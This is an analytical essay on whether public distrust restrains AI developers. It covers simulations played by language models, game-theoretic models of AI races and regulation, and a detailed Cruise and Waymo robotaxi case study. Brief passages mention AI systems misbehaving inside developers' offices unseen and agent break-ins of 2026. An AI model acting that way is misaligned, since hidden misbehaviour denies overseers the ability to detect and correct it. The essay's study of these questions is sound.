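The game master, a language model, determines how large a scandal it would take to push the score from 55 to below 30. The rules include only the guidance that "aggressive moves create backlash", and they mention "global metrics" on a shared screen without defining them. The model therefore has to determine whether anyone notices a reckless act, how angry people become and whether Congress can agree on a law. Two sessions with identical actions could end differently because the model described the voters' reactions differently.

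### Four language models play their own makers

In another simulation, language models play the companies as well as judging them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, and a player can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, investing money, building influence, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's influence. A panel of three models checks that each action obeys the rules before it takes effect.

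Influence is the closest thing in this simulation to public trust. The developers define it as social and political capital, on a scale from 0 to 100, and it directly affects income. A company's market income is proportional to its influence multiplied by its computing power:

income = k × influence × compute

The constant k converts the product of influence and compute into money. If k is 0.001, an invented company with influence of 60 and 200 units of compute has an income of 0.001 × 60 × 200 = 12. If a scandal halves its influence to 30, its income halves to 6. It can then afford less compute in the next turn, which lowers its income again, so its income can fall by more than half in total.

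Under the same formula, a rich company can make up for lost trust by buying compute. With influence still at 30, it can restore its income to 12 by doubling its compute to 400. Compute can replace trust in exact proportion, limited only by its price and by caps on how much each country's companies may buy.

Under the formula, a company that gives up compute also loses income unless its influence rises enough to compensate. If the company cuts its compute by a fifth, from 200 to 160, in the hope that people will think better of it, its influence must rise from 60 to 75 to keep its income at 12. If its influence rises by only a tenth, to 66, income falls to about 10.6. A company that already has influence above 80 cannot make up the loss, because the scale stops at 100. This puts well-liked companies at a disadvantage that need not exist in a real market.

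Influence is a poor stand-in for trust in other ways. Its starting values are based on numbers of monthly users and on data from Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, so they measure popularity rather than trust. A company can also spend effort on reducing a competitor's influence score, whether or not the competitor has done anything wrong. The four sample scenarios include a tariff dispute, a partial nationalisation and a breakthrough in safety research, but no accident caused by an AI developer, so the simulation has not yet covered the event most likely to destroy trust.

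The developers ran dozens of three-turn games and learned most from changing how they scored the players. Part of the score came from a formula that measured resources and progress, and the rest was an alignment grade from a panel of language models. Giving the formula more weight led players to buy compute and invest money, while giving alignment more weight favoured honest messages and restraint in buying compute.

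Some invented figures show why. Accumulating earns a player 80 on the formula and 40 on alignment, while restraint earns 60 and 70. Accumulating wins by 72 to 62 if the formula counts for 80 per cent of a weighted average, but restraint wins by 68 to 48 if it counts for 20 per cent. The two strategies tie at 60 per cent. Only the reward changes, while the player's character and competitors stay the same. This is useful to know about the simulation, but real developers don't receive a score with fixed weights. Investors, customers, officials and employees reward different things, and how much each of them counts is disputed.

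The other results are suggestive at most. Games in which the players exchanged messages ended with higher scores for general prosperity. But the players always told the truth about their actions, an assumption that makes cooperation much easier than in Intelligence Rising, where people often lied. Claude improved most from its starting point. DeepSeek's player became more open and democratic than its assigned values suggested, and the developers could not explain why.

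They report no statistical tests and say they need more and longer games to draw firm conclusions. Claude, GPT and Gemini serve as judges and also play three of the four companies, so the judging may be biased toward reasoning that resembles the judges' own. A larger sample would not remove that possible bias.

### What follows from a rule, and what the public would do

If income depended on influence times compute, as the income formula assumes, a company could always offset distrust by buying enough chips. This follows from the algebra and is not a finding about the public, so no survey could refute it. Whether any real market works this way is an open question.

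Under a different rule, distrust would not reduce a company's income until its influence fell below 30, at which point it would lose its permission to operate. The invented company could fall from 60 to 30 without losing any income, but losing one more point would end its business, however much compute it had. A company should weigh each loss of trust against the cost of chips under the first rule, whereas under the second it can ignore distrust for years but must then put avoiding the threshold ahead of almost everything else. The second rule is closer to the idea of a social licence that people can withdraw, while the first is closer to ordinary lost sales. A designer who tried both could at least find out which conclusions depend on the choice of rule.

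Games make people state an assumption precisely enough to argue about, and they can reveal a consequence that the designer missed. AI 2027 does this without a formula. It tries to describe a hopeful outcome, and its reasoning about China leads to a backlash that gives the distrusted company half the world's computing power. Governments might not behave that way, but anyone who hopes that public anger will restrain a leading developer should have an answer to the possibility.

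No amount of play can show how people outside the game would behave. If a thousand sessions of Contrary Sim produced an average fall of ten points in OpenBrain's regulatory freedom after a scandal, that figure would precisely estimate what the language model acting as game master tends to write. It would estimate what Congress does only if the model represented Congress accurately, which someone would have to establish separately. The human players cannot supply this knowledge, because they have two minutes to choose their actions for half a year, and none of them can lose a job to AI or live beside a noisy data centre during the game.

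Agreement between games is also weaker evidence than it seems. Contrary Sim takes its setting from AI 2027, so it would be no surprise if both showed a public that reacts late. The developers of the language-model simulation noticed several patterns familiar from Intelligence Rising, such as power concentrating in a few organisations and governments struggling to keep up. But both games let companies accumulate resources and have no one playing the public, and similar rules can produce similar results even when both sets of rules are wrong.

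A public-opinion meter in a game teaches players nothing about real companies unless they know how it moves, how it affects the company and where the designer got the numbers. *AI CEO*, a browser game in which the player runs an AI company from 2025 to 2045, lists public opinion on its opening screen beside regulatory standing, which starts at 50 per cent, and existential risk, which starts at 5 per cent. The screen gives no starting value for public opinion and doesn't explain what happens when it is bad. A player can infer from the label only that a chief executive ought to care what people think. The best source for the numbers behind such a meter is the accounts of companies that have lost customers, permits or investors after a publicly visible failure.

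## When does caution pay? Mathematical models of trust and racing

How the public behaves in Contrary Sim depends on what a language model happens to write. A mathematical model instead assigns a payoff to every combination of choices in advance, so anyone can work out when a careful company does better than a careless one. The payoffs may be wrong, but readers can see them, change them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

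### A race without a public

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the basic model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a version of which appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

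A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, so that se/μ = 1/n. This gives

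s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If the five teams' enmity halves, the risk falls to 40 per cent.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capability. For the two teams above, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk of disaster at 50 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and at about 52 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader takes more risks when it sees a competitor close behind. This result is about information on capability, so it is not an argument for hiding how careful a company is.

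The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no customers, voters or regulators. A team that takes reckless risks and avoids disaster faces no penalty, and because the race happens only once, no team has a reputation to protect. When Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, they mean trust between the competing teams, as a way to reduce enmity.

### Users, developers and regulators

The model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes the public as one of three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules properly. In each round, one user meets one developer and one regulator.

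The table shows what each party receives when the user adopts the system, using figures from the researchers' runs with cheap regulation. Adoption brings the developer 4 from the sale and the regulator 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. An enforcing regulator that catches an unsafe developer takes 1.5 from it and spends another 0.5 to do so. The symbol ε now stands for the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe product, which is negative if the product does more harm than good.

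| Developer | Regulator | User receives | Developer receives | Regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user does not adopt the system, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay their 0.5.

Nobody in the model calculates the best choice. Strategies spread by imitation, as members of each population copy others who are doing better. A randomly chosen member A, with average payoff f(A), looks at another member B of the same population and copies B's strategy with probability

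1 / (1 + exp(−β(f(B) − f(A))))

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Alalawi and colleagues mostly set β at 0.1. A regulator that sees another earning 4 more then copies it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they earn the same. Now and then someone tries a strategy at random. Over many rounds, these small biases are enough for the better-paid strategy to take over.

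In the basic version of the model, regulators earn more by cutting corners, whatever the developer does. Because these regulators don't fine unsafe developers, developers earn more by being unsafe, however high the fine is set. Users all adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them on balance, and otherwise none do.

One remedy is for the government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward is 2, catching one brings a net 1.5 after the cost of punishing it. When everyone adopts AI, enforcement is then worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This can create a cycle in which regulators crack down, developers become safe, regulators relax because there are no offenders left to earn rewards for catching, and developers start cutting corners again.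 In simulations with populations of 100, the reward also failed to build any trust if unsafe products did users more harm than good.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding of 4 whenever it meets such a user. Enforcement costs 0.5, so a regulator gains from enforcing once more than an eighth of users behave this way, even if every developer is safe and there is no reward for catching offenders. In the simulations with cheap regulation, this remedy produced safe development and widespread trust.

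But it fails when regulation is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, threatening a loss of 4 is not enough, even if every user makes the threat. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, because evaluators need computing power and expert staff that developers also want. The journal version, *Trust AI regulation?* (2025), reports the same two remedies with the same limits.

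A developer does not win customers by being careful in either version. The table shows that a trusting user pays 4 whether the product is safe or unsafe. If users refuse to buy because the regulator is lax, safe and unsafe developers both lose the sale. Public distrust therefore affects developers only indirectly, by making regulators do their job. This is a poor description of a market in which buyers can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Alalawi and colleagues say that their model does not fully capture the race between companies, and that future models should let users choose between systems. A theory of how habits spread through a large population also fits users better than it fits the handful of frontier developers.

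### The same game played by language models

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large played all three in others. The players knew the payoffs but could not talk to each other.

Letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects with the two models. In single-round games with GPT-4o, the simulated users became more trusting, and the developers and regulators became more careful. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt the system, developers made it unsafe and regulators cut corners, even when the cost of regulation was low.

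In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began cooperatively and became less so, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's players cooperated less at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices reflected both the payoffs and attitudes to companies and governments absorbed from their training data.

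Since the payoffs were identical, the disagreement must come from the language models. It is weak evidence about whether real users would reward good regulators, and a reason for caution about any game in which a single language model stands in for the public. The original equations give the same answer every time, but only because every player in them cares only about the payoff.

### When users can tell developers apart

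In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the regulator and let users learn about individual developers from the news. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a reliable outlet or follow an unreliable one. The reliable outlet judges a developer correctly with probability q, but a user who follows it has an amount deducted from their payoff. The unreliable outlet involves no deduction and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

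Only followers of the reliable outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently, so they provide a developer's whole incentive to be careful. If r is their share of all users, b is the value of a sale and c is the cost of caution, the payoffs imply that caution pays when

r(2q − 1)b > c

The term 2q − 1 is the difference between the probability that the outlet recommends a safe developer, q, and the probability that it recommends an unsafe one, 1 − q. In one of the study's runs, the outlet is right 90 per cent of the time, a sale is worth 0.4 and caution costs 0.2. Caution then pays only if more than 62.5 per cent of users follow the outlet. At 70 per cent accuracy, caution would not pay even if every user followed the outlet.

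People also stop following the outlet when most developers are safe. With the other figures from that run, a user does better to adopt everything and save the cost of the news once the safe share reaches about 88 per cent. Careless developers then exploit the trusting users until the news becomes worth following again. But if the safe share falls below about 30 per cent, users do better to stop using AI altogether, and developers lose any reason to improve.

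The starting point can therefore decide the outcome. When half the developers started out safe, the population went through repeated cycles of vigilance and blind adoption, but when 45 per cent did, it collapsed into a state where developers made unsafe products and nobody used them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting mixtures under a somewhat different set of costs, and 38.6 per cent ended in collapse. In simulations of smaller populations, where people sometimes try something new at random, cooperation consistently recovered from collapse, so it may be less permanent than the equations imply.

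The outlet in the model above always does its job if somebody pays for it. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) let reporters choose between investigating and guessing, and include the regulator again. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, a correct report improves a reporter's reputation by 1, and a wrong one damages it by 1. If every user follows the news, investigating is worth 1 more to the reporter than guessing, before costs. Investigating is therefore the better choice if it costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5. Its advantage shrinks as users stop following the news.

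When reporters always told the truth about developers, users stopped buying from unsafe ones, and safe development no longer depended on enforcement by regulators. When the reward for accuracy was small, both factual reporting and safe development collapsed. Balabanova and colleagues also had reporters investigate the regulators, and the results were similar to those of Alalawi and colleagues, with users' preferences largely deciding whether they adopted AI.

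*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, in which trusting a developer means checking on it less often. In this model, developers can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them completely. A moderate amount of checking is useful even when most products are safe, because carelessness is profitable when nobody checks.

### Who gets the blame

In the media model, a careless developer's bad reputation does not harm its competitors, whereas in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, safe and unsafe developers both lose a sceptical user. Real companies are probably in between, and a simple example with invented figures shows how much their position matters.

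Two firms each choose between caution and speed. Caution costs a firm 12. Speed adds a 10 per cent chance of an incident that destroys 150 of value. If the public blames the whole industry, the culprit loses 100 and its competitor loses 50. If the public blames only the culprit, that firm loses all 150. The table gives one firm's average cost in each case.

| Who is blamed | The firm's choice | Cost if its competitor is cautious | Cost if its competitor races |
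|---|---|---|---|
| The industry | Caution | 12 | 17 |
| The industry | Speed | 10 | 15 |
| The culprit | Caution | 12 | 12 |
| The culprit | Speed | 15 | 15 |

When the public blames the whole industry, caution saves a firm an average of 10 (10 per cent of 100) but costs 12, so each firm races whatever the other does. Each then loses an average of 10 through its own incidents and 5 through the other's, a total of 15. If both had been cautious, each would have lost only 12. When the public blames only the firm responsible, caution saves 15 and costs 12, so both firms choose it.

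The public is equally angry in both cases, since each incident destroys 150. The cases differ only in the spillover, which is the competitor's share of the damage. If speed adds a probability p of an incident that destroys D, and the spillover is s, caution reduces a firm's expected loss by p(1 − s)D. With these figures, caution is worthwhile for the firm only if the spillover is below a fifth, and it is a third when the public blames the whole industry. Greater public anger could make caution worthwhile even then, but an incident would have to destroy more than 180 instead of 150.

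The problem gets worse with more companies. If five companies share the damage equally, being cautious reduces a company's own loss by only 3, though each still loses an average of 15 if all five race.

The two firms could agree to be cautious and save 3 each, which is the logic behind codes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care. But either firm could then save another 2 by secretly racing. The agreement needs inspections or penalties to hold, and players of Intelligence Rising rarely prioritized audits.

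### What has to be true for caution to pay

Even when the culprit takes all the blame, the cautious firm is only 3 better off. That margin assumes that the public hears about every incident. If it hears about only a fraction v of them, caution saves 15v, so its advantage disappears when v falls to 0.8. Some failures are easy to see, such as when Google's AI search summaries suggested in May 2024 adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The suggestion went viral and Google changed the feature, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount. But when an AI system misbehaves inside a developer's own offices, there may be no outside witness. The developer then has a reason to conceal the failure, and a developer that reports its failures honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides them.

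The public must also blame the right firm. Suppose it blames the correct firm for a fraction a of the incidents it hears about, and the competitor for the rest. Caution now saves 15 × v × a. If the public hears about 90 per cent of incidents and blames the correct firm for 90 per cent of those, the saving is 12.15, barely more than the cost. At 85 per cent for both, it is 10.8 and the firm races. Such mistakes are likely when several companies' systems are involved in one failure, or when all the companies use similar methods and only one has been unlucky so far. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit while its competitor Waymo kept driving, and their case is a real test of whether officials can tell two such firms apart.

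Caution is also less worthwhile when the loss it prevents is years away. The firm pays 12 now to avoid a loss that might come in two years, when it may have run out of money or been sold. If it has a 70 per cent chance of still being there, the expected saving drops from 15 to 10.5, which is less than the 12 it pays. A small firm also has less to lose. If it is worth 100 in total, it cannot lose 150, so caution saves its owners at most 10 and they would do better to race. Prometheus in Contrary Sim is in a similar position, because it can run out of money long before its reputation for safety brings any in.

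A firm may win back public trust and still not recover. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models an agency that turns to AI to review grant applications after scientists refuse to review them and flood it with proposals. In the model, public acceptance and the capacity to handle applications follow separate rules. Under the standard assumption about how chance enters the model, every simulated agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, including those that regained the public's trust. Under a coarser but more common method, about half recovered fully, so the result depends heavily on a technical choice. Although an AI company differs from a grant agency, it could similarly regain its customers' trust after its best researchers had left.

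The last assumption is that winning the race is not worth so much that it outweighs any loss of trust. The 12 in the illustration covers only the ordinary cost of caution, such as testing and delay. If there is also a prize for finishing first, and speed raises a firm's chance of winning it by ten percentage points, a prize of 30 is enough to cancel the margin of 3. With a prize of 1,000, caution gives up an expected 100 on top of the 12, and a firm would have to lose more than 1,120 from causing an incident to be deterred. A backlash that large may be impossible, particularly if the winner has become as useful to its government as OpenBrain is in AI 2027.

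A race can continue even when every competitor expects to lose by it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates a model published by Tan in 2025, in which one company leads and another follows. The technology is worth V and is safe with probability π. The follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest, after paying an investment cost I. If the technology is unsafe, each company suffers the same loss D. Their payoffs are:

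leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is identical in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares leading with following. With the invented figures V = 30, π = 0.8, S = 0.2, I = 10 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the technology, but each would rather lead than follow, and making D larger would not change that preference.

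If the leader alone bore the loss from a disaster, the follower would expect to gain 4.8 and neither company would want to go first. Making companies liable for the damage they cause is one of three remedies Kapelko takes from Tan, but it requires an authority strong enough to enforce it, and none exists worldwide. After an ordinary incident, customers can have a similar effect without such an authority by leaving the company at fault. They cannot do so for the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, because everyone would bear that loss, whichever company caused it.

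## Cruise and Waymo: speed, caution and the loss of a permit

In 2023, Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the same two state agencies. That October, one of the agencies suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company never reopened the service. Waymo kept operating and by late 2026 was carrying more than half a million trips a week. Neither is a frontier developer, though Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google. But both built cars that rely on AI to see, predict and steer, and they were racing for the same market. This makes the case one of the closest real tests of whether a loss of trust hurts one AI company and spares its competitor.

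### Two fleets in one city

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Cruise started in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. In California, a self-driving car company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the cars are safe on public roads, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Cities cannot veto these permits.

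Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless rides were still free. Waymo applied on 12 December 2022 to charge for them in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144*. Four days later, Cruise asked to extend its paid service to the whole city at all hours.

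San Francisco's transport officials objected that driverless cars kept stopping in traffic, sometimes in front of buses and fire engines, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Emergency callers had reported 92 such stops between late May and December 2022, the large majority involving Cruise. The city wanted the companies to stay out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour until their cars improved, and to add vehicles in fixed steps. But Cruise's application also drew 39 letters of support, including several from organisations for blind and disabled people.

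On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved both applications by three votes to one. Police and fire representatives had told the commission that week that the cars were "not ready for prime time" (Mission Local, 2023). One of the three commissioners in favour had previously been a lawyer for Cruise. The city then asked the CPUC to suspend both companies' approvals.

California Globe reported that Cruise had 300 cars in the city at night and 100 during the day that month. Waymo had about 250, not all of them on the road at once. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

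The evidence that Waymo was more careful than Cruise is mixed. Waymo took longer to start charging for driverless rides, and its cars caused fewer reported obstructions. Cruise was opening in more cities and had plans for Japan and Dubai. But Waymo asked for much the same freedom in San Francisco as Cruise did, and asked first. The count of 92 stops isn't adjusted for how far each company's cars drove, so it can't show whose cars were worse per mile. At most, the evidence shows that Cruise was expanding faster and had already given the DMV a reason to worry.

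### The collision

The fullest account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

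The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had begun to steer and brake only a quarter of a second earlier and was still travelling at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The software then made the accident worse. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for this side impact the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped for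 good only after the software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Early news stories wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders focused on correcting the error. They showed reporters a video that ended just before their own car hit the woman, and kept showing it after they had the full recording. Meanwhile, Cruise briefed officials, including those at the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

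| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3.45 a.m. | An engineer's message tells colleagues about the dragging |
| 6.00 and 6.45 a.m. | Cruise's leaders discuss it in two meetings |
| 10.05 a.m. | Cruise briefs the mayor's office without mentioning it |
| 10.30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA without mentioning it |
| 11.30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV without mentioning it |
| 3.30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials see it on video and ask about it |

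More than 100 employees had information about the dragging before the first briefing. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In the three morning meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. They did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. NHTSA received the full video that day, and the DMV received it ten days later. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the accident.

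Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but Cruise and GM were its clients, and it interviewed none of the regulators. Its finding about intent also looks generous, because Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

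### From suspension to closure

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Two were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two concerned the risk of continued testing. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

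The suspension applied only in California, but within days Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, saying it wanted to earn back public trust. It recalled all 950 of its driverless systems to install software that would have kept the car still after the collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. The company lost its co-founders and nine other leaders, according to CBT News, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

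Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, roughly one five-thousandth of what GM had put into the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000, although it faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million. Cruise and the CPUC eventually settled on $112,500. Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.

GM's executives said for more than a year that Cruise would return. But on 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*).

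### Which losses could caution have prevented?

Caution would probably not have prevented the first impact, because the woman landed in front of the car less than a second before it hit her. But a more cautious design would have prevented the dragging by keeping the car still after any contact with a person until a human had checked what was under it. Cruise's recall software did something close to this within weeks. The need for such a rule is easier to see after an accident, though, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars would have done better in the same position.

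Slower expansion would have only partly addressed the problem. The woman was the first pedestrian a Cruise car had injured in more than five million miles. If Cruise had driven half as far, it could have expected half as many such situations, but its cars would have handled each one just as badly.

Cruise's incomplete disclosure was its easiest failure to avoid. One more sentence in the DMV briefing would have been enough and would not have delayed the company's expansion, so Cruise could have expanded quickly and still told the regulators everything.

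It is less certain that candour would have saved the permits. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and the timing supports that view, because the DMV acted eleven days after it received the full video. But one of the DMV's grounds was that the cars were unsafe, which would have remained true however open Cruise had been. The DMV might still have suspended the permits, perhaps for a shorter time.

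Caution would not have fixed the third problem, money. Cruise was already making heavy losses before the accident, and a slower company would have gone even longer without much revenue. Waymo could move slowly because Alphabet kept funding it. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that robotaxis were not GM's core business.

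Still, the suspension contributed to GM's decision. Cruise's driverless service stayed closed for more than a year while Waymo gained riders and experience, which helped make the market as competitive as GM said it was. Distrust affected Cruise first through the DMV, then through its staff, and finally through GM's willingness to keep funding it. An owner with more money or more faith in robotaxis might have waited, since Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes Cruise as already resuming operations when GM ended the effort.

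### Did the public blame Waymo too?

San Francisco officials tried to use the suspension against the whole industry. On the day of the DMV's decision, the city attorney again called on the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion of driverless cars (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). But the city had opposed both companies since before the August vote, so the statement does not show that the accident had turned anyone against Waymo.

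The state agencies let Waymo keep its permits, and on 1 March 2024, just over four months after Cruise's suspension, the CPUC allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and down the San Francisco peninsula. In the model of blame, Cruise's suspension had almost no spillover on Waymo's permits. Waymo probably gained on balance, because it lost its main competitor in San Francisco.

National surveys show no lasting damage either. AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks drivers every year how they feel about self-driving vehicles. Early in 2023, before the accident, 68 per cent said they were afraid of them. The figure was 66 per cent early in 2024, a few months after the accident, and 61 per cent a year later. Waymo grew even though most drivers were afraid. Most of those surveyed had never been near a robotaxi, and a yearly survey would miss a loss of trust in San Francisco that lasted only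 weeks, but a long national backlash should have appeared in these figures.

### Waymo's expansion and its record

By late 2026 Waymo was expanding quickly. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 American cities by November. It had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, followed by Las Vegas, and it planned to launch in Germany. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

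Waymo says its cars have 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reports this figure, which covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. The analysis is Waymo's own, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over that distance.

A company can become safer and still have more accidents for residents to be angry about, because it drives more miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, although the crash rate per mile was falling. If a company drives four times as far and its crash rate drops by a quarter, for example, it has three times as many crashes.

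Many of Waymo's failures would also baffle a human driver. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into flooded streets and shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. In May 2026, one drove two passengers through a freeway construction zone while police pursued it. Statistics on serious injuries leave out most such events.

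Newsweek reported in September 2026 that San Diego was cracking down on Waymo and asked whether other cities would follow. Whatever the city did, it did not stop Waymo from expanding there a month later.

### A narrower ban

The DMV eventually acted against Waymo as well. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. A video of the second incident spread widely on social media.

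On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the order became public only six days later, through a local business newspaper. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars kept operating on ordinary streets.

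The two orders suggest that the DMV will restrict an AI company for unsafe performance alone, with no injury and no accusation of concealment. But the agency took all of Cruise's driverless service off the road and only part of Waymo's. The difference may be due to Waymo's openness with the agency, the absence of an injury, or the fault being confined to one type of road. Size may have mattered too. Franks and colleagues found that mines were harder to stop once they were earning revenue, and a service with half a million trips a week has many riders who would complain if it shut down. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

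Luck also played a part. If the Nissan had thrown the woman in front of a Waymo car, Waymo would have faced the questions that Cruise answered badly. It might have answered them better, but there is no record of Waymo handling a similar accident under the same pressure.

### Permits and language models

A robotaxi company needs permission for each place it serves. Nevada's approval of Waymo covers only the county around Las Vegas. The DMV could therefore stop Cruise in San Francisco in a day, without a new law or a trial. A developer that releases a language model over the internet mostly needs no such permit, so California officials cannot stop it in the same way. Public distrust can constrain that developer only through its customers, investors or staff, through new laws, or through limits on the buildings and electricity it needs to train its next model.

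A car accident is also much easier to investigate than most AI failures. It happens on a public street, often in front of witnesses, and the car carries the company's name. Cruise did not tell the DMV that its car had moved after the collision, but the DMV found out from another government agency. By contrast, the public learned of the agent break-ins of 2026 largely from the companies involved.

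## Local opposition to data centres

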